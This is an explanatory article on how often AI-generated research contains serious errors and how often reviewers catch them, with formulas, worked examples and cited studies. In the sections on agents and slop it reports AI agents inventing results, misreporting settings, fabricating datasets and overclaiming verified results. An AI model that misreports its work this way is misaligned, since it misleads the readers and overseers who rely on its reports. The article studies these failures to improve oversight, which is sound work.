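# Error Frequency and Error Detectability in AI-Generated Research

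## What are the error rate and the detection rate of AI-generated research?

AI-generated research is scientific work (papers, proofs, code, data analyses) in which a language model does much of what a researcher would otherwise do. How far a reader can rely on it depends on two quantities. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a serious mistake. The detection rate is the probability that a reviewer of such an output notices the mistake. The two are easy to confuse because people can count only the mistakes that someone has found.

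### How agents produce research, and who checks it

AI-generated research is produced by agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a code interpreter or a literature search and that work in a loop, with the result of one step feeding the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three commercial agents 13 computer-science topics to research on their own. For each topic, an agent searched the literature, proposed an idea, planned and ran experiments, and wrote a manuscript, revising its work along the way. The 117 resulting papers cost about $9 each, and none reached the standard of a leading conference.

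In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University used newer models than the early-2026 agents described above. They gave large groups of agents little more than a topic or the name of a field, a collection of papers and an instruction not to stop. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced 22 complete paper drafts, and material for 23 more, in optimisation theory and the physical sciences. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a proper human review would take more than seven months, at three working days for each potential paper or proposed experiment. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but added that this does not show that none remains.

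Review includes several different checks, the first of which is the author's own. Of the 94 researchers whose survey answers *GhostCite* (2026) analysed, 41.5% copy ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. When agents do the research, other agents can also do this check. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents invented or misreported results on five known occasions, and the coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five before the final draft. The Purdue agents first claimed verified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, but a later audit by other agents found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the number claimed in the final draft is 203. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publishing assumes an author has checked the work and takes responsibility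 for it. This assumption fails when one person can produce more than they can read.

In peer review, a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few experts, who judge mostly the text and recommend acceptance or rejection. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) note in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that journals often do not require authors to share code or data at this stage, and that reviewers don't have enough time to find mistakes in code. In AI review, a language model reads the manuscript and may also inspect the code and experiment logs.

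Replication means repeating a study, either with the original data and code or from scratch. It usually happens after publication, if at all. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite large projects that reproduced 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. They also cite one researcher who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text and succeeded with 63.5%. A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong, since the second team can also make mistakes, but science's reputation for correcting itself rests mostly on replication. Jason Hu, who directs research integrity engagement at the publisher Taylor & Francis, argues in a guest post on the *Scholarly Kitchen* blog that self-correction works only while errors are corrected as fast as they are created.

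### The quantities in symbols

A mistake counts toward the error rate only if correcting it would mean changing or withdrawing one of the paper's claims. A misspelt name or a wrong page number does not count, because it leaves the findings unchanged.

- The error rate, *p*, is the share of research outputs that contain at least one such mistake, whether or not anyone notices it.
- The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that review catches a flawed output. The miss rate is 1 − *d*.
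- The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that review wrongly rejects a sound output.
- The caught-error rate, *C*, is the share of all outputs that are flawed and caught: *C* = *p* × *d*.

Suppose agents write 1,000 papers and 100 of them are flawed, so *p* is 10%. If reviewers catch 30 of the 100, *d* is 30% and *C* is 3%. If they also reject 45 of the 900 sound papers, *f* is 5%. Someone who examines the 75 rejected papers can learn that 30 were flawed. The other 70 flawed papers are published and look like the sound ones.

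Only *C*, the rate of caught errors, is visible, and many pairs of *p* and *d* give the same *C*. An error rate (*p*) of 30% with a detection rate (*d*) of 10% gives a *C* of 3%, and so does an error rate of 4% with a detection rate of 75%. Readers therefore can't interpret a figure for caught errors without a separate estimate of *d*.

The error rate also depends on which draft is measured. The five misreported results that the coordinating agent caught never reached the final draft, so they count toward the error rate of the first drafts but not that of the finished papers. The detection rate depends on the kind of review and the kind of mistake. The overall detection rate *d* is an average over the mistakes present, so it can change when the mix of mistakes changes, even if reviewers work exactly as before.

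### An invented reference and a leaked test set

Language models asked for sources sometimes cite a work that does not exist, with a plausible title, plausible authors and a real journal. The fake reference looks like the other entries to a reviewer skimming the bibliography, but it is easy to expose. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) explains that a reference either resolves to a real work with compatible authors or it does not, whereas a technical claim often needs an expert's judgement. The paper's program, RefChecker, looks up each entry in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for any it cannot resolve. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

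Even here *d* is below 1 and *f* is far from 0. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five such tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33, a detection rate of 97%, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references, a false-alarm rate of 51%. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms (20 of 71) but caught only 18 of the 33. The percentages are rough because the test was small, one document supplied 26 of the bad references, and "problematic" included wrong venues and broken identifiers as well as invented references. They do show that a high detection rate can come with many false alarms. At RefChecker's rate, a paper with 40 genuine references would get about 20 false flags, and a person would have to check each one by hand.

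The other mistake is data leakage. Researchers who build a predictive model normally train it on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set, which stands in for new cases. Leakage occurs when the training uses information from the test set or information the model would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model for predicting hypertension that had the use of blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. Such a model scores well but would be no help with a new patient. The score in the paper is too high, yet the text reads as it would in a sound study.

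Kapoor and Narayanan examined how leakage affected research on predicting civil wars. They re-ran the analyses in the 12 papers that had evaluated a model on a test set and shared complete code and data. Four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. All four had appeared in top-ten political science journals. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that no reader could have caught any of these errors from the text, so *d* for this kind of mistake is close to zero when a reviewer sees only the manuscript.

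People wrote those papers, but agents can make a closely related mistake. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that carry out research from idea to manuscript. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal score computed with access to test results, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when the training or validation results were weak. Neither trained its models on test data, but if a system runs many experiments and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Both systems also sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the paper. *scicode-lint (2026)* describes errors that produce plausible but wrong results as the most dangerous class in scientific code.

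The two examples differ in seriousness as well as visibility. Leakage invalidated the main finding of each of the four civil-war papers. An invented reference usually does not affect a paper's findings, although Fortune (2026) reported that a single one would in principle be grounds for rejection. Under the definition of *p*, it is an error only if a conclusion depends on the nonexistent work, as when a review article counts it as evidence. Otherwise, it is better read as a warning that nobody checked that line of the paper, and perhaps others.

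### Flawed papers and mistakes per paper

Reports about invented references often lead with the number of references, while *p* is a share of papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The citations appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, each reviewed by three to five experts. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 invented references in 14 papers, including seven in a single paper.

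Whether errors are counted per reference or per paper changes the impression even more. Russinovich and colleagues found that usually fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated. Yet about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 contained at least two. Because a paper has many references, the chance that at least one is hallucinated is much higher than the chance for any single reference. If a share *q* of references were hallucinated at random, a paper with *n* references would contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is 22% for *q* = 0.5% and *n* = 50. In practice, hallucinated references cluster, as the paper with seven of them suggests, so fewer papers are affected than the formula predicts.

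The two counts can also change separately over time. If a model writes ten flawed papers with four mistakes each, and a better model leaves one mistake in each of the same ten, the number of mistakes falls by three quarters but *p* stays the same. The flawed papers also become harder to detect. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting any one mistake, independently of the rest, the reviewer has a 76% chance of finding at least one mistake in a paper with four, but only a 30% chance in a paper with one.

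*HalluCitation Matters (2026)* found invented references in 20 papers at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers in 2025. About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references. When automated screening flagged nine or more references in a paper, the suspicion was always confirmed, compared with about three quarters of the time when it flagged three or four.

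### Slop

Slop is the common term of abuse for poor AI output. In research, it can be defined as work that looks competent but is wrong, empty or unsupported. Its flaws count toward the error rate *p*, and its competent appearance lowers the detection rate *d*, because a reviewer who goes by the surface will let it through.

In the 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues studied, the quality of the manuscript was not a reliable guide to the quality of the research. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, an average of 5.45 out of 10, against 5.42 for human submissions to a major conference. When reviewing agents could also open the code and logs, the score for Claude Code's papers dropped by 0.85 points, and human inspectors found that 31% of them reported results or settings that did not match the files. Only 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex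 had such mismatches, but 41% relied on experiments too small to support much of a conclusion. On topics that needed graphics processors, two of the three agents, Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code, got higher marks from the manuscript-only reviewer but lower marks from the reviewers that looked at the files.

So when people report less slop or fewer mistakes, the work may have improved, or its flaws may have become harder to notice. *C* can fall because *p* fell or because *d* fell. In the example of 1,000 papers, *C* drops from 3% to 1.5% either if agents produce half as many flawed papers or if reviewers become half as likely to catch them. Reviewers miss 35 flawed papers in the first case and 85 in the second.

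## How can undetected errors rise while mistakes become rarer?

Undetected errors can rise while mistakes become rarer if reviewers miss a large enough share of the mistakes that remain. If flawed papers become half as common but the share that reviewers miss triples, flawed papers get through 1.5 times as often. This arithmetic doesn't give the real rates, but it rules out some pessimistic accounts and some reassuring ones.

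### Two rates for what gets past review

The undetected error rate, *U*, is the share of all outputs that are flawed and pass review. A share *p* of outputs is flawed, and each flawed output passes with probability 1 − *d*, so

*U* = *p*(1 − *d*).

Reviewers either catch a flawed paper or miss it, which means that *C* and *U* add up to *p*.

A reader of published work faces a slightly different rate, because the papers that reviewers rejected never reach the reader. What does reach the reader is the flawed papers that reviewers missed, *p*(1 − *d*), and the sound papers that they did not wrongly reject, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The error rate among accepted work, *R*, is the flawed part of that total:

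*R* = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, with *p* at 10%, *d* at 30% and *f* at 5%, 70 flawed papers and 855 sound ones pass. *U* is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%, and *R* is 70 out of 925, or 7.6%.

The formula for *R* is easier to work with as odds, the number of flawed papers for each sound one. Dividing the flawed part by the sound part gives

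*R*/(1 − *R*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)].

The odds that a submitted paper is flawed are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the fraction (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) measures how much review improves them. If reviewers reject papers at random, *d* equals *f*, the fraction is 1, and the reader is no better off than with no review at all. The reference checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested show how much the fraction can vary. Deleting everything that RefChecker flagged would cut the odds of a bad reference about sixteenfold, in spite of its many false alarms, while deleting what HalluCiteChecker flagged would cut them by little more than a third. (The sixteenfold figure rests on a single missed reference, so it is very uncertain.)

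When *p* falls, *U* rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than *p* shrinks. If *p* halves, the miss rate has to more than double. *R* is harder to raise, because (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*) has to grow by a larger factor than the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) shrink, and the odds shrink faster than *p* does, since a sound paper replaces each flawed one that disappears. When *p* falls from 40% to 20%, for example, the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.25, a factor of 2.7. The false-alarm rate *f* affects only *R*, so if reviewers reject more sound papers, *U* stays the same but the accepted literature gets worse on average.

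### A worked example with three models

Suppose three successive models write papers. Each makes fewer mistakes than the one before, but the remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose also that reviewers never reject a sound paper (*f* = 0). The rates below are invented.

| Error rate *p* | Detection rate *d* | Caught *C* | Undetected *U* | Accepted, of 1,000 papers | Error rate among accepted work *R* |
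|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% | 640 | 6.25% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% | 840 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 950 | 5.3% |

The error rate falls fourfold between the 40% model and the 10% model, but the number of flawed papers that reach readers rises from 40 to 50, after holding at 40 under the 20% model. The number of flawed papers caught falls faster than the error rate, from 360 to 160 to 50, so an editor who counts only those may conclude that the problem has shrunk sevenfold.

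Going from the 40% model to the 10% model, *U* rises by a quarter while *R* falls. The accepted literature contains ten more flawed papers but also 300 more sound ones, so a given accepted paper is less likely to be flawed. *R* is the right rate for somebody deciding whether to trust a particular paper, while *U* matters more to somebody who relies on the accepted papers as a whole, such as an agency that approves treatments based on them. Going from the 20% model to the 10% model, both rates rise, because the miss rate grew by a factor of 2.5 while the odds of a flawed submission fell by a factor of only 2.25.

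Which model has the higher *R* can depend on *f*. If reviewers became suspicious enough to reject a fifth of the 10% model's sound papers, they would accept 50 flawed papers and 720 sound ones. *R* would then be 6.5%, higher than under the 40% model, while *U* would stay at 5%.

### How much room there is for a rise

*U* cannot exceed *p*, since reviewers cannot miss more flawed papers than exist. This limits the pessimistic claim. Under the 40% model, 4% of papers were flawed and undetected. If a later model has a 10% error rate, *U* is higher than before only if reviewers detect fewer than 60% of flawed papers. At a 5% error rate, they would have to detect fewer than 20%. At 3%, *U* is lower than before even if reviewers catch nothing.

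*U* can rise only if *p* has shrunk by a factor smaller than 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of flawed papers that reviewers used to catch. If they caught 90%, *U* can rise as long as the error rate has fallen less than tenfold. If they caught 30%, *U* can no longer rise once *p* has fallen by 30%. The pessimistic claim therefore requires that review used to work well. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that no reader could have found the leakage errors in the civil-war papers from the text. Detection of such errors could hardly get worse, so nearly any drop in their frequency also reduces undetected errors.

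Similarly, *R* cannot exceed *p* as long as reviewers are at least as likely to reject a flawed paper as a sound one. Accepted papers could be less reliable than submitted ones only if review were worse than chance.

These limits are useful only with an estimated upper bound on *p*. Because *C* is part of *p*, a count of caught errors gives only a lower bound and doesn't show how much higher the error rate is.

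### Easy mistakes and hard ones

The detection rate can fall simply because there are fewer easy-to-catch mistakes. Suppose some papers rest a conclusion on an invented reference, which reviewers with a reference checker catch 95% of the time. Others contain a faulty analysis, which reviewers catch 30% of the time, and no paper has both. These rates are again made up, but a gap between obvious and subtle errors is realistic. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewers with planted errors (known mistakes inserted into real papers), and almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones than of the subtle ones. Now suppose a new model invents far fewer references but is no better at analysis.

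| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Papers resting on an invented reference | 30% | 3% |
| Papers with a faulty analysis | 10% | 10% |
| Average detection rate *d* | 79% | 45% |
| Caught *C* | 31.5% | 5.9% |
| Undetected *U* | 8.5% | 7.2% |

Reviewers catch each kind of mistake just as often as before, but their average catch rate has dropped from 79% to 45% because most of the mistakes they used to catch no longer occur. The rate of caught errors has fallen by four fifths, which greatly exaggerates the improvement, because the rate of undetected errors has fallen by only about a sixth.

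*U* has still fallen, as it must under these assumptions. It is the sum, over all kinds of mistake, of each kind's frequency times its miss rate, so if one frequency goes down and nothing else changes, *U* cannot go up. A falling average detection rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that more errors are going undetected.

For *U* to rise, some other term has to grow. This can happen if subtler errors replace obvious ones. In the example, a faulty analysis is 14 times as likely to go undetected as an invented reference (70% against 5%), so one additional faulty analysis offsets the removal of invented references from 14 papers. If the new model produced faulty analyses in 12% of papers instead of 10%, *U* would be 8.55%, slightly higher than before, although the total error rate had dropped from 40% to 15%. Weaker review would have a similar effect. If faulty analyses stayed at 10%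 but their detection rate fell from 30% to 15%, *U* would be 8.65%.

Undetected errors can rise because a model is given harder tasks, even if neither the model nor the reviewers get worse. Suppose an old model did only routine work, where 20% of its papers were flawed and reviewers caught 80% of the flawed ones. On the same work, 5% of the new model's papers are flawed, and reviewers still catch 80% of those. Because the new model is better, people now use it half the time for hard problems that the old one could not attempt, where 15% of its papers are flawed and reviewers catch 40% of those. Overall, 10% of the new model's papers are flawed, half as many as before, but *U* has risen from 4% to 5%, as with the 20% and 10% models above. A comparison on routine work alone would show undetected errors falling from 4% to 1%.

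The result depends on the new model correcting the flawed papers rather than abandoning them. If it abandons the 270 papers in every 1,000 that would have had an invented reference, the number of undetected flawed papers falls from 85 to about 72, but only 730 papers remain, so *U* rises to 9.8%.

The more serious condition is that no paper has both kinds of mistake. A reviewer who finds an invented reference may reject a paper whose analysis is also wrong. If the two mistakes occur independently, with the same frequencies and detection rates as in the table, *U* before the change is 6.4%, since some papers with a faulty analysis are rejected for their references. Once most of the invented references are gone, fewer of those papers are rejected and *U* rises to 6.9%. Removing the easy mistakes therefore makes undetected errors slightly more common, even though neither the analyses nor the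 reviewing got worse. The effect would be stronger if careless papers tended to have both mistakes, which seems likely.

### The average outgoing quality curve

Engineers who inspected telephone parts worked out a similar effect in the 1920s. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes the procedure used in the Bell System, the American telephone company. An inspector takes a random sample from a batch of parts and accepts the whole batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, the inspector checks every part in the batch and replaces all the defective ones.

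Very good batches pass inspection but contain few defects. Very bad batches nearly always fail, and they leave inspection with no defects. The worst results come from batches of middling quality, which are good enough to pass on a sample but bad enough to contain a fair number of defects. Dodge and Romig plotted the share of defective parts after inspection, the "average outgoing quality", against the share before it. The curve rises to a maximum and then falls. With batches of 1,000, a sample of 145 and one defect allowed, the average share of defective parts after inspection never exceeds 0.5%, whatever the incoming quality.

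*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a plan that tests 52 parts from each batch of 10,000 and passes the batch if no more than three are defective. (An OC curve shows how likely a batch of a given quality is to pass.) When 12% of incoming parts are defective, only 11.5% of batches pass, and 1.4% of outgoing parts are defective. When 6% are defective, 62% of batches pass, and 3.7% of outgoing parts are defective, which is the maximum for this plan. A supplier who halved its defects from 12% to 6% would therefore send the customer nearly three times as many.

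The same can happen with papers. Suppose that a reviewer checks ten claims chosen at random from a paper that makes many more. If all ten hold up, the paper is published as it stands. If even one is false, the authors go through the whole paper and correct everything. Let *q* be the share of claims that are false, counted per claim as with the references earlier. The chance that ten random claims are all true is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, so the share of false claims that reaches readers is about

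*q*(1 − *q*)¹⁰.

When 30% of claims are false, 97% of papers fail a check of ten claims and get a full correction, so only 0.8% of claims are both false and undetected. This share is 3.5% when 9% of claims are false, and 1.6% when 2% are false. An author whose error rate fell from 30% to 9% would therefore pass on four times as many false claims. Further improvement would reduce the number, because the share peaks at an error rate of almost exactly 9%. For *n* checked claims, the peak is at *q* = 1/(*n* + 1), where *q* is the fraction of claims that are false. Checking twenty claims instead of ten moves the peak down to about 5% and halves its height, to 1.8%.

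In this example, the chance that a paper fails the check drops from 97% to 61% to 18% as errors become rarer, even though the errors are no subtler and the reviewer still checks ten claims and recognises every false one among them. The same amount of checking is less likely to find an error when there are fewer errors to find.

The hump depends on strong assumptions, some of which Dodge and Romig state for their own tables. The inspector never overlooks a defect in a part he examines, the sample is random, and a failed batch ends up with no defects. Peer review falls far short of the last assumption, because authors usually fix what the reviewer found and leave the rest alone. In that case, bad work never had most of the protection whose loss produces the hump. If authors corrected only the false claims that the reviewer pointed out, the share of claims still false after review would fall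 as *q* fell.

If the journal discards failed papers instead of having them corrected, accepted papers have had no repairs, so their claims are false at about the original rate of 30%, 9% or 2%. The reader of any one paper is therefore always better off with a better author, and there is no hump. But of every 1,000 papers submitted, 28 are accepted when 30% of claims are false, 389 when 9% are and 817 when 2% are. As the error rate falls, the number of false claims in print still rises and then falls, following the same curve as before, while the share of claims in print that are false falls steadily. This is the same split between *U* and *R* as with the three models, but in claims instead of papers.

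The calculation also assumes that all papers are equally bad. If some authors are careful and others careless, the check rejects mostly the careless authors' papers, so the accepted papers are better than the average submission.

### Checkers who adjust their effort

People tend to check less when they expect to find fewer mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker deciding how long to check an AI-written draft. Longer checking raises the chance of finding a mistake, but with diminishing returns, as in a search where each extra minute has the same chance of finding what is still hidden. The worker stops when the expected benefit of another minute of checking no longer justifies the time.

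The worker stops checking when the remaining risk of a missed mistake falls to a certain level. That level depends on how long a mistake takes to find, how long it takes to repair, and how much time it wastes later if nobody finds it. It does not depend on how many mistakes the AI made. With Lijo's illustrative figures (5 minutes to find a mistake, 10 to repair it and 600 lost if it gets through), the worker stops when the risk is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are flawed, reaching that level takes about 12 minutes, and the worker catches 92% of the flaws. If 1% are flawed, it takes under a minute, and the worker catches 15%. The undetected error rate is 0.85% in both cases, so the better model saves time without making the finished work more reliable. Once a model errs so rarely that checking is not worth starting, *U* equals *p* and falls with it.

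In this model a sensible checker keeps undetected errors level, so a sharp fall in *d* is no cause for alarm. The result changes if the worker stops at the first mistake found instead of reading for a fixed time. Lijo calculates that 0.60% of drafts then go out flawed when 30% start out flawed, 0.77% when 10% do, and 0.84% when 2% do, so slightly more flawed drafts get through as models improve. The constant level also assumes that the search can never be completed. When Lijo had an AI model check nine figures in short financial briefs, a full check was possible, and no errors escaped when the model did one.

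Misplaced trust makes a much larger difference. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are flawed, and a worker with a good idea of its reliability checks them accordingly. The flawed drafts that get through make up 0.85% of all drafts. A better model then replaces it, with 5% of its drafts flawed, but the worker believes the figure is 0.5%. On Lijo's cost figures, an error rate that low does not justify any checking, so all the flawed drafts go out. The error rate has fallen sixfold, but the undetected error rate has risen almost sixfold, from 0.85% to 5%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise identifies workers' misjudgement of AI ability as a reason a better AI may not improve joint results. The bound still holds here, since the undetected error rate does not exceed the error rate.

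Checkers may also put in less effort as errors become rarer, because careful work earns them less. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who correct an AI's output and are paid according to whether the final answer is right. The final answer is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *d*), the same formula as for *U*, except that *d* now depends on the worker's effort. Effort changes the result only when the AI was wrong, which happens on one task in ten at a 10% error rate and one in a hundred at 1%. To keep the worker trying equally hard at the lower rate, the employer has to pay about ten times as much for each correct answer. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. They propose mixing in a fixed share of tasks with known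 errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for careful checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

Few peer reviewers are paid by results, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but its reasoning probably does, at least for reviewers whose main satisfaction comes from finding errors.

### More papers

All the rates so far are shares, but the number of undetected flawed papers is *V* × *U*, where *V* is the number of papers and *U* is the undetected error rate. That number can grow while every rate improves. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to prepare, while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if the number of papers triples and the undetected error rate halves, there are 1.5 times as many undetected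 flawed papers.

Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, which found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. An author at the top of that range would have to cut their undetected error rate by 47% to avoid publishing more flawed papers than before. Agents could increase volume far more, since Zhang and colleagues measured a cost of $9 a paper.

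The calculation assumes that detection holds up when volume grows, which requires reviewers to have time for the extra papers. Suppose that the reviewers in a field can read 1,000 papers a year carefully enough to catch 60% of the flawed ones. With 1,000 submissions, a fifth of them flawed, 80 flawed papers get through. Submissions then triple and the error rate halves. If detection stayed at 60%, 120 would get through. But if the reviewers read a third of the papers as carefully as before and accept the rest unchecked, *d* drops to 20% and 240 get through. In Naito's model, too, once reviewing all the submissions would take more time than reviewers have, either some submissions get no review or all of them get less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this limit, in which the cost of producing work falls with computing power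 while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. Both papers are theoretical, and Naito describes the capacity limit as a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated.

A field may be better off even if it produces more flawed papers. If it triples its output and halves its undetected error rate, its number of sound papers more than triples, as long as reviewers don't reject a larger share of them. *R* also falls, so each paper a reader opens is more likely to be right. Naito argues that people should care about the absolute number of failures in fields where a single failure can do severe harm. Where a wrong paper mostly wastes the time of the few who read it, the share of flawed papers seems the better guide. The number of flawed papers matters more when other work, including that of other agents, automatically draws on everything that has been accepted.

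### Second chances

A journal's rejection seldom ends a paper's life, since the authors can send it elsewhere. If each of *k* reviews is independent and catches a flawed paper with probability *d*, all of them catch it with probability *d*ᵏ, so the paper gets through somewhere with probability

1 − *d*ᵏ.

A review that catches 90% of flawed papers lets 10% through on the first attempt, 27% within three attempts and 41% within five. If the review catches only 50%, 88% get through within three attempts.

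Resubmission raises the undetected error rate most where review catches the largest share of errors, and this reverses the trend across the three models. With a single submission, the undetected error rate is 4% for the 40% model, 4% for the 20% model and 5% for the 10% model. If authors resubmit rejected papers unchanged, up to three submissions in total, the rates become 10.8%, 9.8% and 8.8%. As authors make more attempts, *U* approaches *p*, so a lower error rate matters more. A single journal's detection rate therefore overstates how well a whole system of journals screens out flawed work.

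The formula gives a worst case for two reasons. First, some authors correct the flaw after the first rejection. Second, reviews are not independent. A mistake that one reviewer noticed is probably the kind that others notice too, so the paper is more likely to fail again than the formula implies. If the flaw is an invented reference and all the reviewers run the same checker, resubmitting the paper barely improves its chance of getting through.

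The Bell System's inspectors also used double sampling, in which a batch that narrowly failed on its first sample got a second one. Dodge and Romig limited the total risk by adding the defects from both samples together and setting the limits for the two samples jointly, so that a batch at the worst tolerable quality had about a 10% chance of passing overall. By contrast, when a rejected paper goes to a new journal, the reviewers there usually don't have the earlier reviewers' findings.

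## Are the mistakes of stronger AI models harder to find?

Stronger models' mistakes are harder to find on short problems with known answers. Several research groups have found that checkers miss a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. Stronger models also give fewer wrong answers, and it is less clear whether the higher miss rate outweighs that reduction. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on whole research papers.

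### One checker, weaker and stronger authors

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, as both authors and checkers. Each author attempted 2,347 mathematics problems (from schoolroom arithmetic to olympiad level), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, all with known answers, 64 times each. Checkers received a problem and a worked answer, without the correct one, then wrote an assessment and judged the worked answer correct or incorrect. Each checker judged eight attempts from each author, half of them wrong where possible.

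Weak models also fail on easy problems, which could distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how often checkers rejected wrong answers only on problems that every model being checked had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all checkers rejected fewer wrong answers from stronger models, and this was true in all three subjects. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions or used a checker with 235 billion parameters. It also held for checkers that reason at length before giving a verdict, though the decline seems to have been smaller. Checkers had little trouble with right answers and accepted slightly more of them when they came from strong models.

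The miss rate rises from 32% for Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes to 83% for Qwen3-32B's, a factor of 2.6. By the arithmetic of the previous section, Qwen3-32B leaves more undetected errors if it makes more than about 39% as many mistakes as Llama-3.1-8B. If Llama-3.1-8B were wrong on half of the problems, Qwen3-32B would leave more undetected errors at any error rate above about 19%. Zhou and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, so it probably shows one of the larger differences.

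One reason for the drop is that strong models make fewer obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. More capable models had these flaws in a smaller share of their wrong answers.

They also give an example that points to a second reason. Two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The right answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then counted as even a case it had called odd and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2, the only even prime, but made no other error and got 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B overlooked the same case when it checked this answer and marked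 it correct.

The checker could therefore solve the problem, but it did so only when a contradiction gave it a reason to. If a tidy argument generally makes a checker less likely to think independently, then hard mistakes become even harder to find as the easy ones disappear. One example isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

### Does the weaker model ever come out ahead?

Researchers can use a checker to filter answers. The author answers a problem many times, the checker discards the answers it marks as wrong, and the researchers measure the share of remaining answers that are right. That share is 1 − *R*, where *R* is the error rate among the remaining answers.

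Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from two Google models, Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. The larger model led by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards, a 75.7% reduction in the gap. Across the full sets of problems, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

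The gap narrowed, but Gemma2-27B was still ahead. The text of *Variation in Verification* describes no case in which a weaker model's answers overtook a stronger model's under the same checker. Answers by the small Qwen3-4B, filtered by GPT-4o, were right slightly more often than GPT-4o's own answers (95.4% against 95.2%), but the researchers did not filter GPT-4o's answers in that comparison.

The example of the three models showed that a stronger author can have a lower *R* and still get more flawed work past review. Zhou and colleagues compare accuracy among accepted answers, which does not establish which Gemma model got more wrong answers past the checker.

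A better checker did not help much when a strong model wrote the answers. In mathematics, filtering a strong model's answers raised accuracy by at most about ten points, and GPT-4o was little better at filtering than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. On the hardest problems, checkers that were better at solving problems were hardly any better at judging answers.

### Olympiad proofs by frontier models

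The models in that study are well behind today's. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used models closer to the frontier of its time. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it was false, insufficiently justified or based on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

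The three models then checked the solutions. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest author, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 was the strongest author, with more fully correct solutions. Three authors are too few to establish a trend.

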